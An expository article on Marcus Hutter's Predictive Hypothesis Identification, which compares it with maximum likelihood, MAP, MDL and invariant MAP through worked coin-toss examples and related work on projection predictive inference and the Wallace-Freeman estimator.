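# Marcus Hutter's Predictive Hypothesis Identification

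## Why one hypothesis is chosen, and the usual ways of choosing it

Predictive Hypothesis Identification (PHI) is a rule for choosing a statistical hypothesis by how well it predicts. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist known mainly for a mathematical theory of universal artificial intelligence, proposed it in *Predictive Hypothesis Identification* (2008). The problem behind it comes from Bayesian statistics, in which the best way to predict new data is to average the predictions of every hypothesis, weighted by how credible each is after the data so far, rather than to choose one.

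People still often need a single hypothesis. It is easier to understand and communicate than a distribution over thousands of hypotheses, and it requires less storage and computation. Sometimes it is the only practical option. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification*, a 2005 paper by Jan Poland and Hutter, notes that the full average is often intractable and hard even to approximate. PHI chooses the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to those of the full average. The usual rules use other criteria, such as how probable the hypothesis is or how short a code it allows. These criteria often lead to good predictions too, but they can fail even in an example with only three coin tosses.

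### Three heads in three tosses

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias $\theta$, the probability of heads on any toss. The bias is the *parameter*, the number that distinguishes the hypotheses in the family. The *prior* is a distribution over $\theta$ that represents belief before any toss. A uniform prior spreads belief evenly from 0 to 1, so its density is $p(\theta)=1$ throughout that range.

Now the coin lands heads three times out of three. The *likelihood* of a bias is the probability it gives to the observed data $D$, here $\theta^3$. Bayes's rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the product so that it integrates to 1, which yields the *posterior*:

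$$p(\theta|D)=\frac{p(D|\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}=\frac{\theta^3}{\int_0^1 t^3\,dt}=4\theta^3.$$

The *predictive distribution* holds the probabilities of future data under the average of all hypotheses, with the posterior supplying the weights. For a head on the fourth toss it gives

$$p(\text{head}|D)=\int_0^1 \theta\cdot 4\theta^3\,d\theta=\frac{4}{5}.$$

For $n_1$ heads in $n$ tosses, the same integral equals $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$, which is known as Laplace's rule. It is 1/2 before any toss and approaches certainty only slowly, reaching 31/32 after thirty straight heads.

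Maximum likelihood (ML) chooses the hypothesis that gives the observed data the highest probability. The likelihood $\theta^3$ is largest at $\theta = 1$, so ML chooses a bias of 1. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) chooses the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability or density. Here the posterior is the likelihood times 4, so MAP also chooses a bias of 1. Anyone who keeps only that number will conclude from three tosses that the coin can never land tails, whereas the full average gives tails a probability of 1/5 on the next toss. If the fourth toss landed tails, both estimates would fall to 3/4, but only after an event that had probability 0 under the earlier estimate.

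Hutter was not the first to observe that a chosen hypothesis can predict worse than the average over hypotheses. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, illustrate this with a coin whose chance of heads is 1/3 with probability 2/3 and 2/3 with probability 1/3. The most probable hypothesis puts the chance of heads at 1/3, while the average puts it at 4/9.

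Their example is less damaging to MAP than the three heads. No coin in their class has a bias of 4/9, and 1/3 is closer to 4/9 than 2/3 is, so the most probable coin is also the best single choice for predicting the next toss. After three heads, a coin with bias 4/5 was available, but neither rule chose it. Choosing a single hypothesis loses some predictive accuracy, and choosing it by a rule that ignores prediction can lose more. PHI is an attempt to avoid only this additional loss.

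### Hypotheses that leave the value open

A hypothesis need not fix the bias exactly. Statisticians call it *simple* if it fixes one parameter value and *composite* if it is a set of values, such as "the coin favours heads". For a set $\Theta$ and future data $x$, Hutter takes the prediction of a composite hypothesis to be the average over the set with prior weights:

$$p(x|\Theta)=\frac{\int_\Theta p(x|\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}{\int_\Theta p(\theta)\,d\theta}.$$

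Under the uniform prior, "the coin favours heads" gives the next head a probability of 3/4, the midpoint between 1/2 and 1, while "the coin has some bias or other" gives it 1/2. Both probabilities are averages over the possible biases, weighted by the prior alone, so the three observed heads affect only the choice of set.

Posterior probability is a poor guide to that decision, because hypotheses can be nested and a set is always at least as probable as any of its subsets. If the candidates include "some bias or other", it will be at least as probable as any of the others, however uninformative its predictions are. Hutter presents the ability to handle nested hypotheses as a particular feature of PHI.

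### Two-part codes

The third common rule, the minimum description length principle (MDL), comes from data compression. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, trace it to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen, which introduced the two-part code. Suppose a sender has to transmit the data in as few bits as possible. The first part of the message specifies a hypothesis, and the second part encodes the data with a code designed for that hypothesis. An elaborate hypothesis makes the first part longer and, if it fits well, the second part shorter. Under MDL, one chooses the hypothesis that gives the shortest total message.

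What connects this to Bayes is a fact about codes. A code is prefix-free if no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a receiver can tell where each one ends. The Kraft inequality states that a binary prefix-free code with lengths $L_1, L_2, \ldots$ exists exactly when

$$\sum_i 2^{-L_i}\le 1.$$

The numbers $2^{-L_i}$ therefore behave like probabilities, except that they may add up to less than 1. One can use them as prior weights, or start from a prior and give each hypothesis a code of length $-\log_2$ of its weight. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses this correspondence to turn a measure of a predictor's complexity into a prior that favours short descriptions.

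The rest is one line of algebra. Taking the negative logarithm of Bayes's rule for a hypothesis $H$ gives

$$-\log_2 P(H|D)=-\log_2 P(H)-\log_2 P(D|H)+\log_2 P(D).$$

The first term on the right is the length of the code for the hypothesis, and the second is the length of the code for the data given the hypothesis. The last term is the same for every hypothesis and cannot affect the choice. In a countable class, one whose members can stand in a numbered list, the shortest two-part code thus belongs to the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. (Code lengths ought to be whole numbers, but Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, follow the common practice of ignoring this.)

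An example with three possible coins shows the equality. The fair coin has the codeword 0, the two-headed coin 10 and the two-tailed coin 11, and the data are again three heads.

| Coin | Prior weight | Bits for the coin | Bits for the data | Total | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1/16 |
| Two-headed | 1/4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Two-tailed | 1/4 | 2 | no code exists | – | 0 |

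Each entry in the last column is 2 to the power of minus the total, so both rules select the two-headed coin. If we thought trick coins less likely and gave the two-headed coin a prior weight of 1/64, its own code would take six bits, and the rules would select the fair coin, whose total is four bits rather than six. The totals would be equal after five heads, and after a sixth the rules would select the two-headed coin.

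Two-part MDL is equivalent to MAP here, so it shares MAP's weakness in prediction. With the weights in the table, the posterior is 1/5 for the fair coin and 4/5 for the two-headed one. Averaging their predictions with these posterior weights gives the next head a probability of 9/10, whereas MDL selects the two-headed coin and gives it a probability of 1. Poland and Hutter use the name "static MDL" for choosing one model and predicting with it alone, and they find this procedure throughout machine learning. For example, fitting a neural network with a penalty against overfitting, and then using only the fitted network, is in the abstract a search for an MDL estimate.

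The equality holds for a particular, older sense of MDL. Poland and Hutter concede in a footnote that "MAP estimator" is the more precise term for what they study, partly because many people associate MDL with one specific prior, whereas Poland and Hutter allow any. Vitányi and Li measure description length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and show that the two approaches can then give different results unless the data look random relative to the hypothesis. The MDL methods that Grünwald and Roos survey mostly no longer use two-part codes. They represent each model, meaning a whole family of distributions, by a single distribution, and the Bayesian average over the family is only one of several candidates.

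### What happens when the parameter is rescaled

MAP's choice of a continuous parameter can depend on the scale used to express it, a defect unrelated to the amount of data. No single bias has positive posterior probability, so MAP picks the peak of the posterior density, which is probability per unit of length along the parameter's scale. Stretching the scale unevenly changes the density and can move its peak to a different bias.

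Suppose a second statistician has the same prior beliefs and sees the same three heads, but describes the coin by its log-odds $\phi=\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$. Converting the posterior to the new scale means multiplying it by the stretch factor $d\theta/d\phi=\theta(1-\theta)$:

$$p(\phi|D)=4\theta^3\cdot\theta(1-\theta)=4\theta^4(1-\theta).$$

This peaks at $\theta=4/5$. A third statistician who uses plain odds, $\theta/(1-\theta)$, has a stretch factor of $(1-\theta)^2$ and finds the peak at $\theta=3/5$. All three agree on the probability of every event involving this coin, but their MAP estimates are 1, 4/5 and 3/5.

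The MAP rule itself does not single out a scale, so the reason for preferring one has to come from elsewhere. In this example, the reason for choosing log-odds is that the prediction one wants to match is already known: with a uniform prior on the bias, MAP on that scale gives exactly the answer from Laplace's rule for any number of heads and tails. *Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation* (MacKay, 1998) recommends a similar change of scale. It shows that, for models whose parameters are probabilities, the "softmax" basis, of which log-odds are the two-outcome version, can improve on the traditional one.

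ML does not have this problem because the likelihood is a probability of the data, not a density over the parameter. Relabelling the hypotheses therefore introduces no stretch factor. A two-headed coin makes three heads most probable, whether it is labelled by a bias of 1 or by infinite odds. Relabelling also leaves the predictive distribution unchanged, because the stretch factor cancels the change in the unit of length inside the integral.

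Two-part MDL on a fixed list of hypotheses is also unaffected by relabelling, since each hypothesis keeps the same probability. With a continuous parameter, however, one must first choose grid points. If each point receives the prior probability of the interval around it, points in wide intervals have an advantage over those in narrow ones, so the grid spacing has the same effect as the choice of scale. Hutter's fix, invariant MAP (IMAP), divides the posterior density by a quantity that changes by the same factor as the density when the parameter's scale changes.

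### The 2008 paper

Hutter posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 8 September 2008. It was presented almost two years later at the joint Ninth Valencia International Meeting on Bayesian Statistics and 2010 World Meeting of the International Society for Bayesian Analysis (ISBA) in Benidorm, Spain. *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter* lists it as a sixteen-page paper "presented at" that meeting, with slides and a poster, and gives no journal. According to the University of Valencia's *Valencia International Meetings on Bayesian Statistics*, the meeting ran from 3 to 8 June and its proceedings consist of 23 invited papers with discussion. Everyone else could apply to give a contributed talk or bring a poster, and ISBA asked applicants for a one-page abstract. Presentation at the meeting is therefore little evidence of the paper's quality either way, but the paper consists of derivations, which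 a reader can check directly.

The paper lists the properties that a good rule for choosing hypotheses should have. Above all, it should lead to good predictions, which Hutter regards as the purpose of models. It should also be widely applicable, be practical to compute, and make sense for data that are neither independent nor stationary. Rescaling the parameter should not change its answer. It should handle simple and composite hypotheses, including nested ones, whether the task is estimation, testing or model selection, and in special cases it should reduce to existing methods. Hutter builds the principle from the demand for good predictions alone, using a predictive loss that measures how far a hypothesis's predictions are from the benchmark. He then examines how many of the other properties follow.

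Hutter says only that he had not seen the idea elsewhere, and its ingredients already existed. Grünwald and Roos credit Rissanen and A. P. Dawid, both writing in 1984, with a predictive approach to comparing models, in which one forecasts each observation from those before it and scores the forecasts against what happened. Those scores come from data already observed, whereas PHI compares forecasts of data not yet seen, using the full Bayesian average as the standard.

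## How the predictive loss ranks hypotheses

Suppose we have seen data $D$ and want to predict the next $m$ observations, which together form a sequence $x$. Every hypothesis $\Theta$ assigns each possible sequence a probability $p(x|\Theta)$. So does the full Bayesian average, whose probabilities $p(x|D)$ make up the predictive distribution. The predictive loss compares the two probabilities for each sequence and adds up the differences:

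$$\text{Loss}(\Theta,D)=\sum_x d\big(p(x|\Theta),\,p(x|D)\big).$$

For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. The function $d$ measures the distance between two numbers and is zero only when they are equal. *Predictive Hypothesis Identification* considers several distances between the hypothesis's probability $p$ and the benchmark's probability $q$, including the absolute distance $|p-q|$, the squared distance $(p-q)^2$, the Hellinger distance $(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2$ and the reverse KL distance $q\ln(q/p)$. Summed over all sequences, the reverse KL distance is the extra log loss expected, under the benchmark's probabilities, from predicting with the hypothesis instead of the benchmark. It is infinite if the hypothesis rules out something the benchmark allows, as happens with the bias of 1 that ML and MAP choose after three heads.

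From a given class of hypotheses, PHI chooses the one with the smallest loss. The user has to supply the class, the distance, the number $m$ and a benchmark.

The benchmark is a choice because the predictive distribution has a rival. The coin has some actual bias, and we might prefer to measure how far a hypothesis is from the predictions of that bias. We don't know it, so Hutter's alternative loss averages over the possibilities with posterior weights:

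$$\widetilde{\text{Loss}}(\Theta,D)=\int \sum_x d\big(p(x|\Theta),\,p(x|\theta)\big)\,p(\theta|D)\,d\theta.$$

(If observations depend on one another even when $\theta$ is known, $p(x|\theta,D)$ takes the place of $p(x|\theta)$.)

For squared distance the two losses always select the same hypothesis. Fix one sequence and write $q_\theta$ for $p(x|\theta)$. Its posterior mean is $p(x|D)$, so by the usual decomposition into squared bias and variance

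$$E\big[(p-q_\theta)^2\big]=\big(p-p(x|D)\big)^2+\text{Var}(q_\theta).$$

The variance does not depend on the hypothesis, so it adds the same constant to every candidate's loss. Reverse KL distance has the same property, because the hypothesis enters only through the term $-q_\theta\ln p$, whose posterior average is $-p(x|D)\ln p$.

With absolute distance, the loss against the predictive distribution and the posterior-averaged loss can select different hypotheses. After three heads, with one toss to predict and every value of the coin's bias allowed as a hypothesis, the first selects the posterior mean, 4/5, and the second selects the posterior median, about 0.84. With reverse KL distance, the best single bias is the one given by Laplace's rule for any number $m$ of future tosses, because the expected loss depends on those tosses only through the expected number of heads.

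### "Fair" against "don't know"

Hutter's main example has two hypotheses about a coin. "Fair" fixes the bias at 1/2. "Don't know" is the composite hypothesis that contains every bias from 0 to 1, with a uniform prior. The data contain equal numbers of heads (1) and tails (0).

Maximum likelihood (ML) picks "fair" however weak the evidence is. The probability of the data 01 is 1/4 under "fair" but 1/6 under "don't know", which averages over many biases that fit worse. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation never picks "fair", since a single point has posterior probability 0 under a uniform prior.

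This is slightly unfair to MAP. Someone who thought the coin might be exactly fair would give 1/2 its own prior probability. If that probability were one half, the posterior odds after seeing 0101 would be 30 to 16 in favour of "fair". Hutter grants that MAP and ML can be made to work for nested hypotheses, but PHI does not need any prior probability concentrated at 1/2.

With $m=1$, PHI ranks the two hypotheses equally because they and the full average all assign probability 1/2 to each outcome of the next toss. With $m=2$ and absolute distance, the losses are as follows.

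| Data so far | Probability that the next two tosses match (full average) | Loss of "fair" | Loss of "don't know" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | don't know |
| 01 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 2/15 | don't know |
| 0101 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 4/21 | fair |

In the last row, the full average gives 00 and 11 a probability of 2/7 each, and 01 and 10 a probability of 3/14 each. "Fair" gives all four sequences 1/4, so it is off by 1/28 on each and its loss is 4/28, or 1/7. "Don't know" gives 1/3 each to 00 and 11 and 1/6 each to 01 and 10, so it is off by 1/21 on each and its loss is 4/21.

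The middle column shows why the choice changes. All three forecasts give the same probability of heads on the next toss, and differ only in the probability that the toss after it will match. That probability is 2/3 if we start from complete ignorance, and 1/2 if we know the coin is fair. The full average gives 3/5 after two tosses, which is closer to 2/3, and 4/7 after four, which is closer to 1/2. After $n$ tosses, the losses are $1/(n+3)$ for "fair" and $n/(3(n+3))$ for "don't know", and they cross at $n=3$.

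The information one toss gives about the next therefore matters once there are two or more tosses to predict. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) isolates the same effect. The full Bayesian probability of two zeros in a row equals the square of the mean probability of a zero, plus the posterior variance. In the paper's worked example, this probability is 0.375, compared with 0.340 when only the posterior mean is used.

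The choice also depends on how far ahead we predict. With the data fixed at 0101, "fair" has the smaller absolute loss when the number of future tosses $m$ is between two and seven, but at $m = 8$ its loss is 0.420 and that of "don't know" is 0.413. For eight tosses, the number of heads has a variance of 2 under "fair" and 4 under the full average. The full average has the larger variance because the coin could still be quite lopsided after only four observations, and this would show more in a longer sequence. The variance under "don't know" is too high, at 6.7. Hutter explains that we can still learn from the future data under a vacuous hypothesis, but not under a wrong fixed parameter.

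The switching point depends on the distance $d$. With reverse KL distance it is five tosses instead of eight, because the fair coin gives lopsided sequences very little probability and log loss penalizes such errors heavily. The principle doesn't determine which distance is right, so in borderline cases the user's choice of $d$ determines which hypothesis is selected.

Throwing away four observations to predict eight tosses may look odd, in large part because there are only two candidates. After 0101, a third hypothesis, "the bias is between 0.17 and 0.83", would reproduce the full average's forecast for two tosses almost exactly, and PHI would choose it over the other two.

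### Batch, offline and online use

In the coin example, the hypothesis predicts all $m$ tosses jointly, which Hutter calls batch prediction. The batch may be finite, or we may keep the hypothesis indefinitely as background knowledge, in which case $m\to\infty$. Under a composite hypothesis, the predictions still change within a batch as tosses are observed. For example, under "don't know" the probability of a head rises after each head.

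In offline prediction, the ranking of hypotheses does not depend on how many observations we predict. We select a hypothesis once and use it to predict each of the next $m$ observations separately, ignoring the ones in between. Many fitted models are used this way after training. For independent and identically distributed data, Hutter proves that the posterior-averaged loss of offline prediction is $m$ times the loss for a single observation, so changing $m$ does not change which hypothesis has the lowest loss. This is because the posterior may change with new observations, but its average over their possible outcomes equals the current posterior. For a coin, "fair" and "don't know" therefore tie for any $m$, and an interval of biases affects the loss only through its midpoint, whatever its width.

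Online prediction means selecting a new hypothesis before every observation and using it once. Each step is then a separate problem with $m=1$, and Hutter does not treat the online case further.

A practitioner therefore has to know how a hypothesis will be used before choosing it. ML, MAP and MDL don't require this information. The requirement is a burden, but the coin example shows that a hypothesis good for one use can be poor for another.

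### Relabelling, and counting instead of listing

Both losses compare probabilities of data, and the parameter appears only inside averages. Rescaling the parameter therefore cannot change what PHI selects, so the three statisticians whose MAP estimates disagreed would agree under PHI.

We can also relabel the data, for instance by recording the logarithm of a length instead of the length. For discrete data, this doesn't change the ranking, whichever distance we use. For continuous data, it multiplies the probability densities by a stretch factor, but the ranking stays the same if the distance is an *f-divergence*. This is a distance of the form $q\,f(p/q)$, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The stretch factor cancels in the ratio $p/q$, and the remaining $q$ offsets the change in the unit of integration. Absolute, Hellinger and reverse KL distance are f-divergences, but squared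 distance isn't. Squaring the densities leaves an extra stretch factor, so squared distance could select one hypothesis for lengths and another for their logarithms.

Computing the loss looks hopeless for large $m$, since a hundred tosses can fall in $2^{100}$ ways. But for a coin, every sequence with the same number of heads has the same probability, both under any hypothesis and under the full average. The number of heads is a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that contains everything the data reveal about the parameter. We can group the sequences by the number of heads, $t$:

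$$\text{Loss}(\Theta,D)=\sum_{t=0}^{m}\binom{m}{t}\,d\big(p(x_t|\Theta),\,p(x_t|D)\big),$$

where $x_t$ is any one sequence with $t$ heads. That leaves $m+1$ terms: nine instead of 256 for eight tosses, and 101 for a hundred. Hutter proves a general version for all the distances above, on the condition that past and future data are independent once the parameter is known. Many standard families have such a statistic. Neural networks and most other large models do not, and for them the sum has to be approximated.

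### Needing the full answer first

PHI looks circular. We want a single hypothesis because the full Bayesian average is inconvenient, but we have to compute that average to find the hypothesis.

Even if we can do the computation once, we may not want to repeat it, store it or explain it. Barbieri and Berger (2004), in *Optimal predictive model selection*, make the same distinction for regression. They argue that someone who needs a single prediction should use the model average, and that choosing one model makes sense when outside constraints require a single model for repeated use.

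This answers the objection when the aim is to save storage or make the result understandable, but not when nobody can compute the average. In that case, PHI depends on approximations or on the limiting cases in which it reduces to a simpler rule.

There is little reason to expect the selected hypothesis to predict better than the average it summarises. In *To select or not to select*, Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026) tested how often choosing a simpler model improves predictions on new data. In their simulations of linear, logistic and nonlinear models, the largest model typically matched or beat the selected one, as long as its prior kept the predictions sensible as the model grew. When selection did help, they suggest that the prior may have been poor. They still recommend a smaller model when cost or explainability matters, which is the situation PHI is designed for.

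### When every model is wrong

A more serious difficulty is that the benchmark, the predictive distribution that Hutter calls the gold standard for prediction, is optimal only if the class of models contains the truth.

Suppose the class contains only two coins, with probabilities of heads 0.2 and 0.8, equally probable at the start, and the real coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. After three more heads than tails, the odds are 64 to 1, and the full average gives the next toss a 0.79 probability of heads. More data won't fix this, because over a long run of fair tosses one side usually leads by far more than three. A fixed half-and-half mixture of the two coins would correctly predict 1/2 every time.

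PHI inherits the error. When the candidates are the 0.8 coin and the composite hypothesis "one coin or the other", PHI selects the 0.8 coin for the next toss because 0.8 is closer to 0.79 than the composite's prediction of 1/2 is, even though 1/2 is exactly correct.

Real models behave in much the same way. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews results showing that the posterior concentrates around the parameter whose distribution is closest to the truth in KL divergence, even if that distribution is far from the truth. More data reduce the effect of a badly chosen prior, but generally not the effect of a wrong model. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) examines a method in which a language model writes the candidate statistical models, so there is no reason to expect a true one among them. It warns that Bayesian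 weights can then concentrate on a single wrong model, and proposes stacking, which chooses the weights by how well the combined models predict held-out observations.

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*. They point out that a Bayes posterior scores each parameter value on its own predictions and then averages the scores, whereas their method averages the predictions first and scores the result. On the fair-coin data, this would keep the weights near half and half, because the mixture predicts better than either coin. They prove that with enough data, and under regularity conditions, their method predicts strictly better than the Bayes posterior whenever some average of the models predicts better than every single model. If the true distribution is in the class, the difference between the methods shrinks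 towards zero. However, their method can't simply update the old weights when a new observation arrives.

These are problems with Hutter's benchmark, $p(x|D)$, more than with the rule of choosing the closest hypothesis. The loss requires only some distribution over future data, so one could replace $p(x|D)$ with a stacked or predictively oriented average and minimise as before. But Hutter's theorems would not automatically carry over, and the posterior-averaged loss would need new weights.

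A precaution that takes less work is to test the benchmark before summarising it. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) examines where each observation falls within the distribution predicted for it from the other observations. These positions spread evenly when the model is good, but generally stay uneven as the data grow when it is wrong. Another test is to compute both kinds of posterior and compare them. In a seismic example in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025), the two nearly coincided when the model had the sensors in the right places. When it had them in the wrong places, the two differed clearly and the Bayes posterior was overconfident near the sensors. PHI itself cannot detect a poor benchmark, because a predictive loss close to zero shows only that the summary is faithful to the benchmark.

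### Other methods that stay close to the full average

Barbieri and Berger's work on model selection resembles PHI more closely than Hutter suggests. He cites it among earlier work on predictive inference that, he writes, bears no resemblance to PHI apart from "ideological similarities". They consider linear regression, where a model is a choice of which variables to include, and show that a model's expected squared error equals a constant plus the squared distance between its prediction and the model-averaged one. The best single model is therefore the one whose prediction is closest to the average, as in PHI, except that they compare point predictions rather than whole distributions.

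Under restrictive conditions, the predictive loss ranks the *median probability model* first. This model includes every variable whose total posterior probability of belonging in the model is at least 1/2. Suppose the candidates are a constant, a straight line and a parabola, with posterior probabilities 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40. The linear term belongs in the model with probability 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65 and the quadratic term with probability 0.40, so the median probability model is the straight line, even though it is the least probable of the three. MAP would choose the parabola.

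The median probability model can lose this optimality when variables are correlated. Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, tested cases with two variables. When both belonged in the true model, the median probability model was the best single choice in 92% of cases, while the most probable model was best in 89%. The median probability model is still in use. *SelectPFN* (2026), a neural network for choosing variables, reports it as its single model alongside an averaged prediction.

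Projection predictive inference is closer still to PHI. The analyst first builds the best-predicting model available, called the reference model, and then looks for a smaller model that makes nearly the same predictions. In *Advances in projection predictive inference*, McLatchie, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues (2023) measure how close the predictions are using what Hutter calls reverse KL distance. One of their examples takes 13 body measurements from each of 251 people and looks for the smallest set of measurements that still predicts body fat well. They trace the approach to a 1968 paper by Dennis Lindley, published forty years before Hutter's.

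A small model in projection predictive inference usually gets its own distribution over parameters, fitted to the reference model's predictions. But a composite hypothesis in PHI has only its prior weights, so the data can influence which set we choose but not the weights within it. However, PHI applies outside regression and accounts for the number of future observations.

The two lines of work seem to have had little contact. Hutter does not cite Lindley, and neither the 2018 paper on the median probability model nor the 2023 survey of projection cites Hutter. Projection has the same weak point as PHI, and its practitioners have had to address it on real data. In the 2023 survey, McLatchie and colleagues recommend checking the reference model's simulated predictions, its performance on held-out data and its sensitivity to its prior before projecting. They advise against using projection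 if no suitable reference model can be built.

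## How MAP, maximum likelihood, MDL and moment matching appear as limits

*Predictive Hypothesis Identification* shows that the predictive loss becomes much simpler when the number of future observations $m$ is far larger or far smaller than the number of past observations $n$. When $m$ is far larger, the loss leads to a corrected form of MAP, which is the same as maximum likelihood under one particular prior. When it is far smaller, the loss leads to matching the mean and then the variance of the posterior. Hutter also finds a resemblance to MDL between these extremes, but it is much weaker than the other two results.

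### Long batches and invariant MAP

Suppose the data are independent and identically distributed with one unknown parameter, and the posterior-averaged loss uses Hellinger distance. The sum of $(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2$ over all sequences is 2 minus twice the *overlap* $\sum\sqrt{pq}$. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that never produce the same data. The best hypothesis is therefore the one with the largest overlap with the true parameter value, averaged over the posterior.

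If two parameter values differ by a small $\delta$, their overlap for a single observation is about $1-I\delta^2/8$. $I$ is the Fisher information, the expected squared slope of the log-likelihood, which measures how easy it is to tell a value from its close neighbours using data. For a coin with bias $\theta$ it is $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, so a small change in $\theta$ is easier to detect near 0 or 1 than near 1/2. Overlaps multiply across independent observations, so the overlap for $m$ of them is about $\exp(-mI\delta^2/8)$.

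As a function of $\delta$, this is a bell curve that narrows as $m$ grows. Eventually the posterior density barely changes across it, and we can take the density outside the integral:

$$\int e^{-mI\delta^2/8}\,p(\theta+\delta|D)\,d\delta\;\approx\;p(\theta|D)\,\sqrt{\frac{8\pi}{m\,I(\theta)}}.$$

Since $m$ affects every candidate equally, the best single value maximises $p(\theta|D)/\sqrt{I(\theta)}$. This value is Hutter's invariant MAP (IMAP) estimate. With several parameters, the determinant of the Fisher information matrix replaces $I$. The derivation requires a large $m$ but not a large $n$, so it applies even after three tosses.

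After three heads and a uniform prior, IMAP maximises $4\theta^{3.5}(1-\theta)^{0.5}$, which peaks at 0.875. A change of scale multiplies the posterior density and $\sqrt I$ by the same factor, so the three statisticians whose MAP estimates disagreed would all get 0.875. For $n_1$ heads in $n$ tosses, IMAP gives $(n_1+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$. With one toss to predict, the same loss is smallest at about 0.83, and this value rises towards 0.875 as the number of tosses to predict grows.

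The Jeffreys prior has a density proportional to $\sqrt{I}$, or to $\sqrt{\det I}$ with several parameters. Dividing the posterior by this factor cancels the prior and leaves the likelihood, so IMAP becomes ML. Hutter calls this a "nice reconciliation of MAP and ML", but it also brings back ML's implausible estimate of 1 after three heads. The bias selected under the Jeffreys prior stays below 1 for any finite batch size $m$ but tends to 1 as $m$ grows, even though averaging over all biases under that prior gives a 1/8 probability of a tail on the next toss.

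IMAP picks the value with the best chance of being almost exactly right, because Hellinger distance is bounded. Over a long batch, data can distinguish almost any two biases, and every distinguishable error gives a loss close to the maximum of 2, so being moderately close reduces the loss very little. With the uniform prior and 1,000 tosses to predict, the loss is about 1.72 for a bias of 0.875 and 1.74 for 0.8.

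### The limit depends on the distance

With reverse KL distance, the best single bias after three heads stays at 0.8 regardless of batch length. Hutter conjectures that PHI reduces to IMAP for other distances, and thinks this is likely for a family that includes the absolute distance. His formula for reverse KL implies the conjecture cannot hold for all the distances he considers. Reverse KL loss is unbounded, and it is always larger for an estimate farther from the true bias.

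Squared distance gives yet another estimate. After three heads, the full average gives a run of $m$ further heads a probability of $4/(m+4)$, far more than it gives any other sequence. Squaring makes that sequence dominate the loss, and a single bias has to be close to 1 to match its probability. The best bias is about 0.97 for $m=100$ and tends to 1 as $m$ grows.

Absolute distance should behave like Hellinger distance, because its total is also at most 2 and the same narrowing argument applies. The choice of distance matters, because after the same three heads and with the same uniform prior, the long-batch answer can be 0.8, 0.875 or 1.

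### Other routes to the same formula

IMAP's formula was more than twenty years old in 2008. Wallace and Freeman had published it in 1987 as part of minimum message length (MML), a coding approach closely related to MDL. Makalic and Schmidt (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory and First-Order Bias of the Wallace-Freeman Estimator*, give a modern derivation. A sender who states a parameter value in a message has to round it, which amounts to dividing the parameter's range into cells and naming one of them. Wide cells take fewer bits to name, but the rounded value then fits the data less well. Where the Fisher information is high, rounding does more damage, so the cells should be narrower. With one parameter, the best width is about 3.5 standard errors, or 0.17 for a roughly fair coin tossed 100 times. Apart from constants, the total message length is

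$$-\log p(D|\theta)-\log p(\theta)+\tfrac12\log\det I(\theta),$$

which is smallest exactly where IMAP's ratio is largest.

Jermyn (2005), in *Invariant Bayesian Estimation on Manifolds*, reached the formula through geometry. Defining a point of highest density requires a way to measure volume in the parameter space. Jermyn argues that the measure should come from how much the distributions of the data differ between parameter values, because any other choice would bring in information that belongs in the prior. That measure is the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information. Jermyn regards the rounding in MML as an indirect way of defining the same volume.

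Druilhet and Marin (2007), in *Invariant HPD credible sets and MAP estimators*, wanted a version of MAP that did not depend on the parameter's scale and that agreed with ML when the prior was uninformative. With a uniform prior and one coin toss that lands heads, their estimate of the probability of heads is 3/4 on any scale, whereas ordinary MAP can give anything from 1/3 to 1 depending on the scale. Hutter's paper cites none of this work, but it adds a reason based on prediction for using such an estimator.

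*Risk-averse estimation, an axiomatic approach to inference, and Wallace-Freeman without MML* (2018) points out that even within MML, the Wallace-Freeman estimator is a convenient approximation to a better but usually intractable code. In *An Axiomatisation of Error Intolerant Estimation*, Brand (2024) derives the estimator without codes or approximations. Brand assumes that all errors beyond a vanishingly small tolerance are equally bad. The loss between two parameter values must not depend on how the parameters or data are expressed, or on which other values are in the class. For discrete data, adding irrelevant noise must also leave the loss unchanged. Under some smoothness conditions, the Wallace-Freeman estimator is the only one that meets these requirements for a continuous parameter.

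Many losses satisfy these requirements, including squared Hellinger distance and, for discrete data, KL divergence. KL can therefore also lead to IMAP, provided the loss from large errors is capped. A long batch caps this loss for Hellinger distance but not for reverse KL.

Brand says an estimator of this kind suits a scientist who has to commit to one theory, or a medical program that has to settle on one diagnosis before recommending treatment. A program that bids for online advertisements hundreds of thousands of times should minimise its expected loss instead. Ordinary forecasting is usually more like the bidding, because its errors add up and an estimate that is nearly right still has value. The reverse KL answer of 0.8 therefore seems the better choice there.

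Makalic and Schmidt prove that, under regularity conditions, the Wallace-Freeman estimator converges to the true value and has the same large-sample distribution as ML. The two estimates differ by an amount of order $1/n$, where $n$ is the sample size. For a coin with a uniform prior, the Wallace-Freeman estimate is shifted from the ML estimate towards 1/2 by about $(\tfrac12-\theta)/n$. Under the Jeffreys prior there is no shift.

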